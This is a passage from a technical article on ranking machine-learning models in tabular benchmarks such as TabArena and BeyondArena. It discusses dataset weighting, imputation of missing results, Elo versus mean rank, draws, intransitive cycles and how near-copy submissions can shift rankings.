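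Near-duplicates are a cruder version of the same problem, because a dataset that appears twice counts twice. Erickson and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks included 118 artificial datasets generated from physics formulas known as the Feynman equations, and 62 variants of the Friedman functions, another set of test formulas. If they had added all 180 to their own 51 datasets, the formula-based datasets would have had 78% of the weight.

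They matched names automatically, then checked by hand for renamed copies, alternative versions of the same data, and collections that repeat one task. When Purucker and colleagues gathered datasets for BeyondArena, they found many that people had re-uploaded under new names without crediting the source. They concluded that they could identify duplicates only by tracing each dataset to its origin.

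Weighting every dataset equally still requires someone to decide what counts as one dataset. BeyondArena includes separate heart disease datasets from Cleveland, Hungary and Long Beach, each with 13 columns of patient information. Together they have 2.1% of the total weight, but they would have 0.7% if they were counted as one dataset.

### How the ranking changes across BeyondArena

TabArena gave no weight to problems where a random split would be wrong. BeyondArena adds two kinds of such problems. In a temporal split, the test cases come later than the training cases, as when a bank predicts next month's defaults. In a grouped split, all rows from one source go in either the training set or the test set, so the model must make predictions for a hospital or customer that was not in the training data.

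Purucker and colleagues compared three tabular foundation models with eight traditional ones, including neural networks and gradient-boosted trees that they tuned and ensembled. They found that the better family depends on the kind of dataset:

| Kind of dataset | Number | Share of weight | Family that does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 103 | 73% | Foundation models |
| Temporal split | 21 | 15% | Traditional models |
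| Grouped split | 18 | 13% | Traditional models |
| Up to 1,000 training rows | 52 | 37% | Foundation models |
| 1,000 to 10,000 training rows | 38 | 27% | Foundation models |
| Over 100,000 training rows | 22 | 15% | Traditional models |

Across all 142 datasets, the tuned and ensembled RealMLP came first with a rating of 1283, ahead of the foundation model TabPFN-2.6 at 1224. Foundation models significantly outperformed the other models on half of the datasets but fell far behind on the large ones. A foundation model could have come first on a benchmark with fewer large datasets.

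The subsets overlap, which makes it hard to tell why a model does badly on one of them. For example, 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. To separate the effects, Purucker and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries on each dataset, using all of the dataset's properties at once. More than 100,000 rows worsened its rank by about 8 places, and a grouped split by about 6. A temporal split made almost no difference once they accounted for size, so foundation models apparently had trouble with the temporal datasets because many of them were large.

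Even two sets of datasets chosen by similar rules can produce different rankings. BeyondArena contains 49 of TabArena's datasets and 20 new ones that also have random splits and fall within TabArena's size limits. Foundation models dominated on the 49 but lost to RealMLP on the 20. Purucker and colleagues attribute this to the new datasets, several of which are near the upper size limit and many of which have a lot of columns or columns with many categories.

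Newer models have narrowed these gaps. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that its model ranks first on BeyondArena overall, while tuned neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large datasets. When tables of more than 100,000 rows are excluded, the model matches the best of those networks on grouped and temporal data. *Seldon TFM family* shows a similar pattern, with Seldon second on the 103 datasets with random splits and fourth on all 142. The company notes that its models do not account for temporal or grouped structure.

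### What happens when a model can't run

TabArena replaces a model's missing results with those of the default random forest, a practice known as imputation. This restores equal weights across datasets but can substantially change a model's ranking.

TabPFNv2 was limited to 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and 10 categories. Its tuned and ensembled entry ranked first on the 33 datasets within those limits, but eleventh on all 51 with its 18 missing results filled in. It still had the lowest error on 11 datasets, more than any other entry.

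Erickson and colleagues also report each entry's average place, which lets readers estimate how much the missing datasets hurt TabPFNv2's ranking. TabPFNv2's average place was 14.9 out of 44, and the random forest's was 33.1. If the random forest did about as well on the 18 datasets TabPFNv2 couldn't run on as it did elsewhere, TabPFNv2's average place on the other 33 was about 5.

TabArena replaces missing results with a random forest's score because the random forest is fast and weak enough to penalize a model that can't run, but not unreasonably weak. Neuralk-AI's TabBench uses CatBoost's score instead. Default CatBoost had an average place of 14.0 at TabArena's launch, so using it to fill the gaps would have given TabPFNv2 an average place of about 8, compared with 8.5 for RealMLP, which came first. This rough estimate suggests that the rule for missing results could by itself have moved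 TabPFNv2 from eleventh to near the top.

The penalty makes sense for someone who wants one model for every table, and it may even be too mild, since a model that can't run produces no predictions. It seems harsh if users can switch to another model, because few would choose a default random forest when CatBoost is available. For someone whose tables all have 2,000 rows, the 18 gaps don't matter.

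If the gaps were left empty instead, a model's rating would come only from the datasets it ran on, and its developers could raise the rating by declaring the model unsuitable for the datasets where it does badly.

On BeyondArena, TabPFN-2.6 and another foundation model, TabDPT, have filled-in results for all 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. But foundation models look weak on large tables even when nothing is filled in. Purucker and colleagues also ran TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 on those 22 datasets, and both fell far behind the traditional models. Fewer results should need filling in as models' limits rise. *TabPFN-3.5* gives that model's limits as a million rows and 6,000 columns.

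### Should some datasets count for more?

The Elo fit works with any weights, so a benchmark could give each kind of problem a fixed share of the total weight. If classification and regression each had half the weight in TabArena, a regression dataset would count 2.9 times as much as a classification dataset. If random, temporal and grouped splits each had a third of the weight in BeyondArena, a dataset with a grouped split would count almost six times as much as one with a random split.

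The argument for doing this is that the number of available datasets is a poor guide to how common or important a problem is, because it depends on what people have published and under what terms. Erickson and colleagues had to leave out several promising datasets because of the default licence for competitions on Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests. Purucker and colleagues list the uneven numbers of datasets as a limitation of BeyondArena, and say its overall leaderboard over-represents some kinds of data and under-represents others.

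One could also weight datasets by their relevance to a particular user. Purucker and colleagues describe two people with the same table of transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split is right for her. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a model that works on transactions later than those it was trained on. The 21 temporal datasets matter most to Bob, so 15% of the weight is far too little for them.

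However, these weights are judgements too. Giving each kind of split a third of the weight is no more correct than using 73%, 15% and 13%. Grouping the datasets by size or field would be just as reasonable, and could produce a different ranking. Because the groups overlap, giving temporal data more weight also gives large tables more weight.

Unequal weights also make the ranking less certain, because it then depends more on a few datasets. If each of BeyondArena's three kinds of split got a third of the weight, its 142 datasets would provide about as much information as 80 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for weighted samples.

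Custom weights also give developers another way to make their own model look good. Equal weighting removes that option, though whoever picks the datasets still has a lot of influence. Four of BeyondArena's authors are affiliated with Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN. In this case the choice didn't obviously help the company, since a traditional model came first in the original results. (Chatbot Arena largely leaves the weighting to its visitors, since the kinds of questions they vote on most often count most.)

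TabArena and BeyondArena publish separate rankings for different kinds of data, so Bob can look at the temporal one without anyone having to agree on weights. Purucker and colleagues consider any subset a valid basis for a claim if it is large enough. The size condition matters because there are a great many possible subsets, and with enough to choose from, most good models will rank first on one of them. For example, *Seldon TFM family* reports that Seldon ranks first on BeyondArena's 10 datasets that have three or more categories, fewer than 1,000 training rows and few columns.

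## What is lost when a result counts only as a win or a loss?

For each dataset, an Elo leaderboard uses the order of the models and discards the differences between their scores. Errors of 0.110, 0.112 and 0.150 produce the same three match results as errors of 0.110, 0.149 and 0.150, or of 1, 2 and 3,000. The fit uses only the match results, so later steps cannot recover the differences.

### An example with 51 datasets

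Suppose a benchmark has 51 datasets, as TabArena does, but only two models, P and Q. P wins on 30 datasets, each time with an error 0.1% below Q's. Q wins on the other 21, each time with an error 20% below P's. If the loser's error is always 0.1, the results look like this:

| Number of datasets | P's error | Q's error | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0999 | 0.1000 | P |
| 21 | 0.1000 | 0.0800 | Q |

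Suppose model P beats model Q on 30 datasets and loses to it on 21. P then leads by 400 × log10(30/21), or 62 Elo points, and the lead would be the same whether Q won its 21 matches by 90% or by 0.001%. If switching from P to Q raises the error by 0.1% on the 30 datasets and cuts it by 20% on the 21, the average cut is about 8%, and most users would choose Q. P is the better choice only in unusual cases, such as a competition that awards prizes by rank, or for a user whose datasets all resemble the 30 that P won.

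Less information is usually lost on a leaderboard with many entries, because some of the other models' errors fall between P's and Q's. Say there are 44 entries, and P finishes one place above Q on the 30 datasets but ten places below it on the 21. P then has 30 more wins than Q on the first group and 210 fewer on the second, so Q gets the higher rating even though it loses most of its matches against P. The number of places between two models roughly reflects the gap between their errors, but it also depends on which other models are entered. A 20% lead, such as an error of 0.08 against 0.10, is still only one place if no other model's error falls between the two.

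### What the ratings gain in return

Ratings based only on the order of models' errors don't change under any increasing transformation of a dataset's errors. Converting dollars to euros, taking logarithms or squaring every error leaves the same winners. *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 77 datasets of Raman spectra, which are laser measurements that reveal what a sample is made of. It rescales the errors on each prediction target to run from 0 to 1 before matching models against each other, so that every target contributes equally. This step can't change a winner, so it is unnecessary for the Elo ratings.

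Counting only wins and losses is useful because Elo ratings then don't depend on how the error is expressed, whereas the size of a win does. For the same predictions, a 20% reduction in RMSE is a 36% reduction in mean squared error. Raising ROC AUC from 0.990 to 0.992 cuts the error (1 − AUC) by 20% but increases the score by only 0.2%. Any method that uses the size of a win has to choose one of these measures.

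Squaring the errors can change which model wins when a benchmark averages errors over several splits before comparing them, as TabArena originally did. Suppose one model has an RMSE of 1 on the first split and 5 on the second, while another has 3.1 on both. The first model has the lower average RMSE, 3 against 3.1. If the errors are squared before averaging, the second model wins, 9.61 against 13. This can't happen if each split is a separate match.

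Ignoring magnitude also limits the effect of one extreme result. If a software bug made P's error a million times too large on one of the datasets it had won, its record would go from 30–21 to 29–22 and its lead from 62 points to 48, while an average of the raw errors would become useless. But ignoring magnitude also hides real failures, because occasional absurd predictions lower a model's rating no more than near misses do, provided its wins and losses are the same.

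### The choice of metric still matters

The invariance covers different ways of writing one metric, but two different metrics can name different winners. Take four customers, of whom two will repay a loan and two won't, and two models that estimate each customer's chance of repaying:

| | Two who don't repay | Two who repay | ROC AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 51%, 52% | 53%, 54% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
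| Second model | 10%, 60% | 55%, 90% | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The first model ranks both repayers above both defaulters, so its AUC is perfect. But its estimates are all close to 50%, and log loss is better when correct estimates are more confident. The second model ranks one of the four pairs in the wrong order, yet its log loss is much better. The first model wins the match under AUC and the second wins under log loss, and no transformation converts one metric into the other.

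TabArena uses AUC for datasets with two categories. Koddenbrock and colleagues instead use F1, a score that combines false alarms and missed cases, and average it over the categories. They avoided AUC partly because some of their models don't produce reliable probabilities. With the same models and dataset, the two benchmarks could therefore produce different winners.

### Differences within the noise

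Measured errors depend on the random choice of training and test cases, and often on random steps in training. Even if two models are equally good on a dataset, one will have a slightly lower error by chance and get a full win.

Across many datasets, these lucky wins tend to cancel out, so they mainly make the ratings less precise. With only 51 datasets, the effect can be substantial. Two copies of one model that differed only in their random numbers, and played only each other, would end up at least 62 points apart about a quarter of the time, a gap at least as large as P's lead over Q.

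Koddenbrock and colleagues address an extreme case of the problem by scoring every match as a draw on prediction targets that seem to have no learnable connection to the spectra. A numerical target counts as learnable if at least one model explains more than 5% of its variation. A categorical target counts as learnable if at least one model's F1 is more than 0.05 above that of always guessing the most common category. This rule prevents wins and losses on targets where every model is guessing. It doesn't address near-ties on the other targets, and it would not apply to a dataset like TabArena's anneal, where every model is almost perfect.

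### Calling near-ties draws

A more general remedy is a threshold. If two scores differ by no more than a set amount, the match is a draw. evaluma offers this option and demonstrates it on its invented example of four models and seven datasets, where model A has the highest mean score but only the third-highest rating. A threshold of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, turns 10 of the 42 matches into draws:

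| Model | Rating without a threshold | Rating with a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1312 | 1224 |
| C | 1037 | 1043 |
| A | 842 | 939 |
| D | 808 | 794 |

The order stays the same and the overall spread shrinks, but A's lead over D grows from 34 points to 145. In five of the ten draws, D had beaten A by 0.01 to 0.04, and A now gets half a win for each.

The example also shows that, with a threshold, nearly identical results can count very differently. On the first dataset, B scores 0.087 and D scores 0.033, a difference of 0.054, so B wins. On the second, they score 0.082 and 0.036, a difference of 0.046, so they draw. B gets twice as much credit for the win as for the draw.

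A threshold for draws also brings back the problem of units. A model that raises AUC from 0.95 to 0.99 removes 80% of the error, yet a threshold of 0.05 would make that a draw. Applying the same threshold to house prices in dollars requires deciding what 0 and 1 mean. The threshold could instead be a percentage of the error, but the result then depends heavily on the percentage chosen. At 0.05%, P still leads Q by 62 points. At 1%, all 30 of P's wins over Q become draws, and Q leads by 152. At 25%, every match is a draw and the two models are level.

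Draws can also be inconsistent with one another. If three models have errors of 0.100, 0.104 and 0.108 and the threshold is 0.005, the first draws with the second and the second draws with the third, but the first beats the third. If a new model really is slightly better than an old one on every dataset, a threshold can hide the improvement by turning every comparison between them into a draw.

### Testing each dataset for significance

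One can test whether the difference between two models on a dataset is larger than chance would explain, instead of fixing a threshold in advance. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) do this in *Lost in Aggregation* with TabArena's results for 27 models. They take the difference between two models' errors on every split of a dataset and apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those favouring one model outweigh those favouring the other by more than chance would usually produce. They use the test to find the models that share first place on each dataset and don't recalculate the Elo ratings, but a leaderboard could use it to decide which matches are draws.

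Counting a match as a draw unless a one-sided test finds a significant difference requires repeated runs, which take computing time. The smallest p-value the test can give is 1/2ⁿ, when one model has the lower error on all n splits. With TabArena's minimum of nine splits, that is 1 in 512, well below the usual 5% limit. RamanBench has three splits, so the smallest possible value is 1 in 8, and every match would be a draw. At least five splits are needed to get below 5%.

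Even with enough splits to run the test, it can miss real differences. Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result may only mean too little data, and that treating the two models as equal is not formally correct, but they do so as an approximation. The splits also reuse the same rows, so they aren't fully independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. The 5% limit is another cutoff. When Tschalzev and colleagues compared limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, the choice mainly changed the number of datasets on which differences counted as insignificant.

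For P and Q, the test might not help at all. If P's error is 0.1% lower on every split, the difference is significant, however little anyone cares about it. (Scoring each split as a separate match, as TabArena now does, has the same limitation. It turns a win by luck into something close to half a win, but P would still get full wins.)

### Rating by margin of victory

Some sports ratings give more weight to big wins. The World Football Elo Ratings, an unofficial ranking of national teams, multiply K by 1.5 after a two-goal win and by 1.75 after a three-goal win. FiveThirtyEight, a former American news site, rated American football teams with a multiplier based on the logarithm of the points margin. A 21-point win counted about one and a half times as much as a 7-point win between the same teams. The site also reduced the multiplier when the favourite won, since favourites tend to win by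 more and would otherwise have become overrated.

A joint fit has no K, but one could divide each match between the models according to their errors. For example, P's share could be Q's error divided by the sum of both errors. P would get 0.50025 of a win on each of its 30 datasets and 0.444 on each of the other 21, which puts Q ahead by 16 points, the order most users would want. But squaring the errors first almost doubles Q's lead, to 31 points. The ratings also lose their usual meaning, because a gap of 400 points no longer means that one model has the lower error ten times as often as the other.

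Margins work better in football because a goal counts the same in every match. No leaderboard that ranks models by measured error appears to use a margin-of-victory rating. TabArena and RamanBench both score each match as 1, ½ or 0 and report the size of the differences in separate columns. Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark from the team behind Chatbot Arena, comes closer to using margins. A language model judges pairs of answers and can call one "significantly better", which the original scoring code counted as three wins. This avoids the problem of units because the judge uses the same scale for every question.

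### How benchmark authors defend the choice

Tschalzev and colleagues, whose first author also worked on TabArena, write that TabArena uses Elo as its main metric because every dataset has equal influence and the scales of the errors don't matter. In the October 2025 version of the TabArena paper, Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that Elo ignores the size of a win or loss, and they call the equal weight of datasets its key advantage. Equal weight alone is a weak argument for Elo, since an average can also count every dataset once, though datasets with widely spread scores would then affect the ranking more.

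Koddenbrock and colleagues note that a model that barely loses every match gets the same rating as one that loses every match by a wide margin. They therefore also report a normalized score and improvability, the average percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the given model's, so that readers can judge whether a difference in rank matters in practice. evaluma's *Distance from the Best* also presents Elo and improvability as complementary, with Elo measuring how often a model wins and improvability measuring how far it is from the best.

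Koddenbrock and colleagues say that TabArena added improvability because its reviewers raised the same concern. But the launch version, which lacks the thanks to reviewers found in the October version, already defines improvability in its appendix and lists it for every entry. The reviewers may have persuaded the authors to make the metric more prominent, but probably didn't prompt them to invent it.

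Ignoring the size of wins changes some rankings more than others. The evaluma tutorial ranks 14 models on 19 datasets about the Earth's surface, both by Elo and by the mean of the middle half of each model's scores, which does take their size into account. The two rankings differ only in the order of the top four models and of the bottom two, and no model moves more than two places. The model with the highest Elo rating is third by the average, with 0.542 against 0.544 for the first. The tutorial attributes the different order at the top to genuine consistency in head-to-head matches. With averages this close, it could also come from a few narrow wins that would go the other way in a new set of runs, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the ratings alone.

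## Does Elo say anything that mean rank does not?

Elo and mean rank always put the models in the same order if every model has a score on every dataset and the datasets are weighted equally. A model's mean rank is its average place across the datasets, where 1 is the best. Elo adds a scale that converts to odds of winning, and a way to rank models when some results are missing.

### Why the two orders must agree

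If M entries run on a dataset, the entry in place r beats the M − r entries below it. Tied entries share their places just as they share their wins, so this still holds with ties. Averaged over all datasets, it becomes

mean rank = M − wins per dataset

Ranking models by mean rank is therefore the same as ranking them by total wins. The remaining step is to show that Elo ratings also give this order.

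The fit maximizes the log-likelihood of the match results. Raising one entry's rating slightly changes the log-likelihood in proportion to a sum with a term of 1 − p for each match the entry won and −p for each match it lost, where p is its predicted chance of winning that match. This sum equals the entry's actual wins minus its expected wins. If it were not zero, raising or lowering the rating would improve the fit, so at the best fit every entry's expected wins equal its actual wins.

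All the entries face nearly the same opponents, the only difference being that no entry plays itself. To remove that difference, suppose each entry also plays itself once per dataset and gets half a win. Then, for an entry with the rating R,

wins per dataset + ½ = sum over all M entries j of 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − R)/400))

The right-hand side is now the same increasing function of R for every entry, so an entry with a higher rating must have more wins and therefore a lower mean rank.

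In the example with 15 datasets, A, B and C have mean ranks of 1.53, 2.00 and 2.47, the same order as their ratings of 1241, 1120 and 1000. The launch table of Erickson and colleagues lists both measures for all 44 entries, and both give the same order. The only tie is in mean rank, where tuned RealMLP and default TabM both round to 17.8. Their Elo ratings are one point apart.

When every entry has a result on every dataset, the Elo fit uses only each entry's total wins, so one could compute the whole Elo column from the mean-rank column without knowing the errors. One can also compute mean ranks from Elo ratings. Putting the 44 published ratings into the Elo formula gives the default random forest 10.9 wins per dataset and a mean rank of 33.1, which matches the published figure. For RealMLP, which came first, the formula gives a mean rank of 8.6, against a published 8.5.

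An L2 penalty like the one in *LightTAR* shrinks the gaps between ratings but can't change their order, because it only adds another term that rises with the rating. The Elo and mean rank orders can differ slightly if the two measures use different matches. For example, if Elo treats every split as a separate match, mean rank must also be computed from the ranks on each split to guarantee the same order. This may be why Tschalzev and colleagues describe the orders on the live leaderboard as nearly identical rather than identical.

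### Where the result comes from

Almost a century ago, Ernst Zermelo proved in a paper on chess tournaments that if all players meet equally often, their fitted strengths are in the same order as their total scores. The statistician Mark Glickman credits the result to him in *Introductory note to 1928*. Lester Ford proved it again in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. Butler and Whelan (2000) call it familiar in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

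Zermelo devised his method for tournaments in which some pairs of players meet more often than others, or never. In balanced tournaments, people had long ranked players by counting wins, with a draw as half a win, according to the introduction to a modern edition of his paper, Zermelo (2001). A complete benchmark grid is balanced, because every model is run on every dataset, so his method isn't needed to rank the models.

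According to Glickman, Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that, among models in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings, only the Bradley–Terry model has this property. With the bell curve that Elo first used, the best-fitting ratings need not follow total wins even on a complete grid.

On a complete grid, a win over the weakest entry counts as much toward a model's place in the table as a win over the strongest, because all models face the same opponents. *DiagnosticIQ* lists as an advantage of its Elo ratings that beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. That intuition comes from chess, where the difference matters because players face different opponents.

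The claim could still be true of *DiagnosticIQ*, whose matches don't seem to form a complete grid. Its 29 models make 406 pairs, and its 633,252 matches can't be divided equally among them. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, probably produces no match. If each of those questions counted as half a win for both models, Elo would give the same ranking as the number of correct answers.

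### What the scale adds

Tuned RealMLP and default TabPFNv2 had mean ranks of 17.8 and 19.4 at TabArena's launch. Readers can't tell from these ranks how often RealMLP had the lower error, but they can estimate it from the 32-point Elo gap, which corresponds to 55% of datasets. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) uses strengths that convert to a chance of winning in the same way.

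But the 55% is only an estimate from the two models' records against all the models. Anyone who has the grid can count how often one beat the other, and the count may be quite different. The estimate is more useful to someone who has only the leaderboard.

The Elo scale also stretches the ends of the table, as these pairs from the launch leaderboard show:

| Pair of entries | Gap in mean rank | Gap in Elo | Elo points per place |
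|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP and TabM, both tuned and ensembled | 0.7 | 17 | 24 |
| RealMLP tuned, TabPFNv2 default | 1.6 | 32 | 20 |
| Random forest default, extra trees default | 0.9 | 30 | 33 |
| k-nearest neighbours tuned, k-nearest neighbours default | 1.4 | 151 | 108 |

Gaining one place in mean rank takes about five times as many Elo points at the bottom as in the middle, because extra points help most against opponents of similar strength. Going from level with an opponent to 100 points ahead raises the chance of winning from 50% to 64%, while going from 800 points behind to 700 behind raises it only from 1.0% to 1.7%. An entry in the middle has many close opponents, so a few points are enough to gain a place. Default k-nearest neighbours is hundreds of points behind nearly every other entry, so it needs far more.

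The same thing happens to a model that wins almost every match. But the top of the launch table was hardly stretched, because even RealMLP finished behind seven or eight other entries on average.

Elo's stretching of the scale is more useful to someone who cares about ratios than to someone who cares about differences. Default k-nearest neighbours beat an average of 1.2 of the other 43 entries per dataset, and the tuned version beat 2.6, more than twice as many. That is a big improvement on a scale of odds, but both are near the bottom, so the 151-point Elo gap hardly matters to someone choosing a model.

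### When results are missing

Mean rank becomes misleading if the entries ran on different datasets, because third out of three and third out of 44 both count as 3. Even with equal numbers of entries, some may have had easier opponents. Suppose 30 datasets each have results for only two models:

- On ten datasets, E beats D 6–4.
- On another ten, E beats F 9–1.
- On the last ten, G beats F 6–4.

| Model | Mean rank | Elo rating (F = 1000) |
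|---|---|---|
| E | 1.25 | 1382 |
| G | 1.40 | 1070 |
| D | 1.60 | 1311 |
| F | 1.75 | 1000 |

Mean rank puts G ahead of D because G won six matches and D won four. But D played the strongest model and G played the weakest. The Elo fit adjusts for opponent strength and puts D 241 points ahead.

This assumes that E is equally strong on all the datasets it ran on. If E is bad at the kind of data in its matches against D, D's rating will be too high. Results on real benchmarks are seldom missing at random, since models usually fail to run on particular kinds of tables, such as large ones.

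TabArena doesn't use this ability. It fills in missing results, so its grid is complete and its Elo and mean-rank columns contain the same information about the results.

### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

Since both measures count wins against everyone, the order of two models can depend on which others are in the table. Suppose A beats B on three datasets out of five. With no other models, A leads by 70 Elo points. Now add a model C, with these results:

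| Order, best first | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| B, C, A | 2 |

A now has 6 wins, B has 7 and C has 2. The mean ranks are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, and B leads A by 53 Elo points. A still beats B 3–2, but the ratings predict that A will beat B only 42% of the time.

A new entry affects the gap between two others only on the datasets where it finishes between them. Here, C does this on the last two datasets, moving A from second place to third. On a large leaderboard, one new entry can therefore change the difference between two mean ranks by at most one place, and usually by much less, though even a small change can swap two close models.

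People have argued about the same effect in elections. If we treat each dataset as a voter who ranks the models, mean rank is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. His contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, held that a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote should win. A beats both B and C by 3–2, so it should win by Condorcet's standard, but it comes second.

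Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) adjust Zermelo's strengths to satisfy a version of Condorcet's principle. If every model in one group beats every model outside it in a majority of comparisons, the whole group must rank above the rest. A would come first under that rule.

One can also defend B's lead, because A finished behind both B and C on two datasets, while B never finished below second. If C is a serious alternative, this is some evidence about the size of A's losses, which a 3–2 record leaves out, but the evidence is much weaker if somebody added C only to fill up the table.

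### The case against tests based on mean ranks

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) object to using mean ranks to decide whether two models really differ, in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* Under the usual test, a difference is significant if the gap between the two mean ranks exceeds a threshold, but both the gap and the threshold depend on the other models in the comparison.

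In one of their examples, models A and B each win ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any test of those two alone shows no difference. The researchers then add three more models. All three beat A on the ten datasets where A is weak, but only two of them beat B where B is weak. The mean ranks become 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B, a significant difference. An Elo fit to the same results puts B about 310 points ahead, which predicts that B will beat A 86% of the time, even though each won ten datasets.

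Adding other models can also hide a real difference between two models. In a second example, one of two models is clearly better, and a test that compares only those two detects the difference 94% of the time. When three much better models are added, the mean-rank test detects it less than 5% of the time. The gap between the original two stays the same, but the threshold for detecting it rises with the number of models.

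Benavoli and colleagues also tested seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared a basic naive Bayes classifier with a more elaborate version of it, repeating the comparison with each possible pair of the other five classifiers included. The test found a significant difference between the two versions for seven of the ten pairs.

"Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?" recommends comparing two models with a test that uses only their results, such as the sign test, which counts wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For the two naive Bayes classifiers, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 whichever other classifiers are present. Someone choosing between two models on a leaderboard can likewise ignore the Elo column and compare their results on the datasets on which both ran.

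### Cycles

Sometimes no ranking can match all the head-to-head results. On a single dataset this can't happen, because errors are numbers and always have an order. Across datasets it can:

| Dataset | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose that, over three datasets, model A beats B 2–1, B beats C 2–1, and C beats A 2–1. All three models have three wins, a mean rank of 2 and the same Elo rating. The ratings therefore predict an even chance in every match, although one model in each pair won two of the three.

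*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact condition under which ratings can reproduce all the win rates. For any three competitors A, B and C, the Elo gaps implied by A's record against B, B's against C and C's against A must add up to zero. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then C must be 200 below A. In the example, each 2–1 record implies a gap of about 120 points, and the three gaps add up to 361 instead of zero.

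Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among programs that play the board game Go. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network, which judges positions, and one using its policy network, which suggests moves. The third was a program called Zen. They fitted ratings to these three and five other programs:

| Match | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction | mElo's prediction |
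|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column is from the researchers' own extension, multidimensional Elo or mElo, which gives each competitor two more numbers, x and y, besides its rating r. On the natural-logarithm scale, the predicted log odds that i beats j are

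ri − rj + xi × yj − yi × xj

The last two terms can give i an advantage over j without making i stronger against everyone. Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as it should. Adding these terms improves match predictions, but the extra numbers don't rank the competitors, so a leaderboard would still have to sort by r.

Later work has found similar patterns. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which trained teams to play simulated football, reports three teams whose results against one another didn't fit any single order. *CHSM8* (2026) rated chess models from their games against the program Stockfish. A model rated 1890 also played two models rated 2001 and 2021. Elo's formula gives it expected scores of 35% and 32%, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. The paper also fits one rating per model to all 64,746 games, but warns that the uncertainty ranges are too narrow because a single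 number can't account for these results.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that a Bradley–Terry fit may give unstable or distorted rankings if the comparisons between language models contain many short cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to such data. Its title refers to combinatorial Hodge theory, which Balduzzi and colleagues used to split results into a part that ratings can express and a cyclic part that they can't.

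A cycle in a benchmark often means that the models are good at different kinds of data. To choose a model in the three-dataset example, it helps to know which dataset is most like one's own.

### Can near-copies shift a ranking?

Developers can move a model ahead of a rival in mean rank by also submitting a weaker version of it. In the five-dataset example, C finishes directly behind B on every dataset, as a slightly weaker version of B would, so B's developers could have moved B ahead of A by submitting a model like C. Benavoli and colleagues describe the same problem in research papers that compare a new algorithm and several weaker variants of it with one existing rival. Where the new algorithm wins, the variants often finish between it and the rival, which makes its lead look larger.

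The effect could have decided first place at TabArena's launch, when RealMLP led TabM by 0.7 places in mean rank. Adding an entry that always finished directly behind TabM's best entry would have left TabM's mean rank unchanged but moved RealMLP down one place on every dataset where TabM beat it, about 48% of them according to the ratings. Two such entries would have worsened RealMLP's mean rank by about 0.95 places and probably put TabM first.

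An exact copy of TabM would have had much less effect. It would tie with TabM on every dataset and lower TabM by half a place each time, about the same drop as for RealMLP.

Most models in TabArena appear in three versions, some of them near-copies. The effect probably evens out somewhat among those models, but at launch TabICL and TabDPT had no weaker versions to push their rivals down. The effect also depends on how close the versions are. CatBoost's three entries were within 57 points of one another, while LightGBM's were spread over 326.

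Adding copies of one model can also raise the rating of another developer's model. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A, so all three should get the same rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B another easy opponent and A another hard one. A Bradley–Terry fit then puts B about 180 points above A.

Their remedy, Nash averaging, treats the evaluation as a game between two players. Each chooses a mixture of competitors that the other player's mixture can't beat on average. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their own mixture. Each competitor's rating is its average log odds against the equilibrium mixture instead of against the whole field. With one copy of C, each of the three competitors makes up a third of the mixture. With two copies, each copy makes up a sixth, and A, B and C still have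 equal ratings.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) and *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extend this idea to games with more than two players, so that the questions can be a player too. The first paper also simulates what happens when developers keep adding whichever model gets the highest Elo rating. The models specialized more and more in the skills that the questions tested most often, because improving those raised the rating fastest.

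Nash averaging also has drawbacks, which Balduzzi and colleagues discuss. It takes the choice of what matters away from the user, and a small change in the results can abruptly change the mixture. If one competitor beats all the others, the mixture consists of that competitor alone, and every competitor's rating depends only on its results against that one.

A simpler precaution is to fit the ratings with one entry per model. Erickson and colleagues already do this in their significance tests, using only the tuned and ensembled version of a model when there is one. Somebody still has to decide when two models with different names count as the same model, which isn't always obvious on a leaderboard with several generations of the same foundation models.

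## What does improvability measure, and when does it disagree with Elo?

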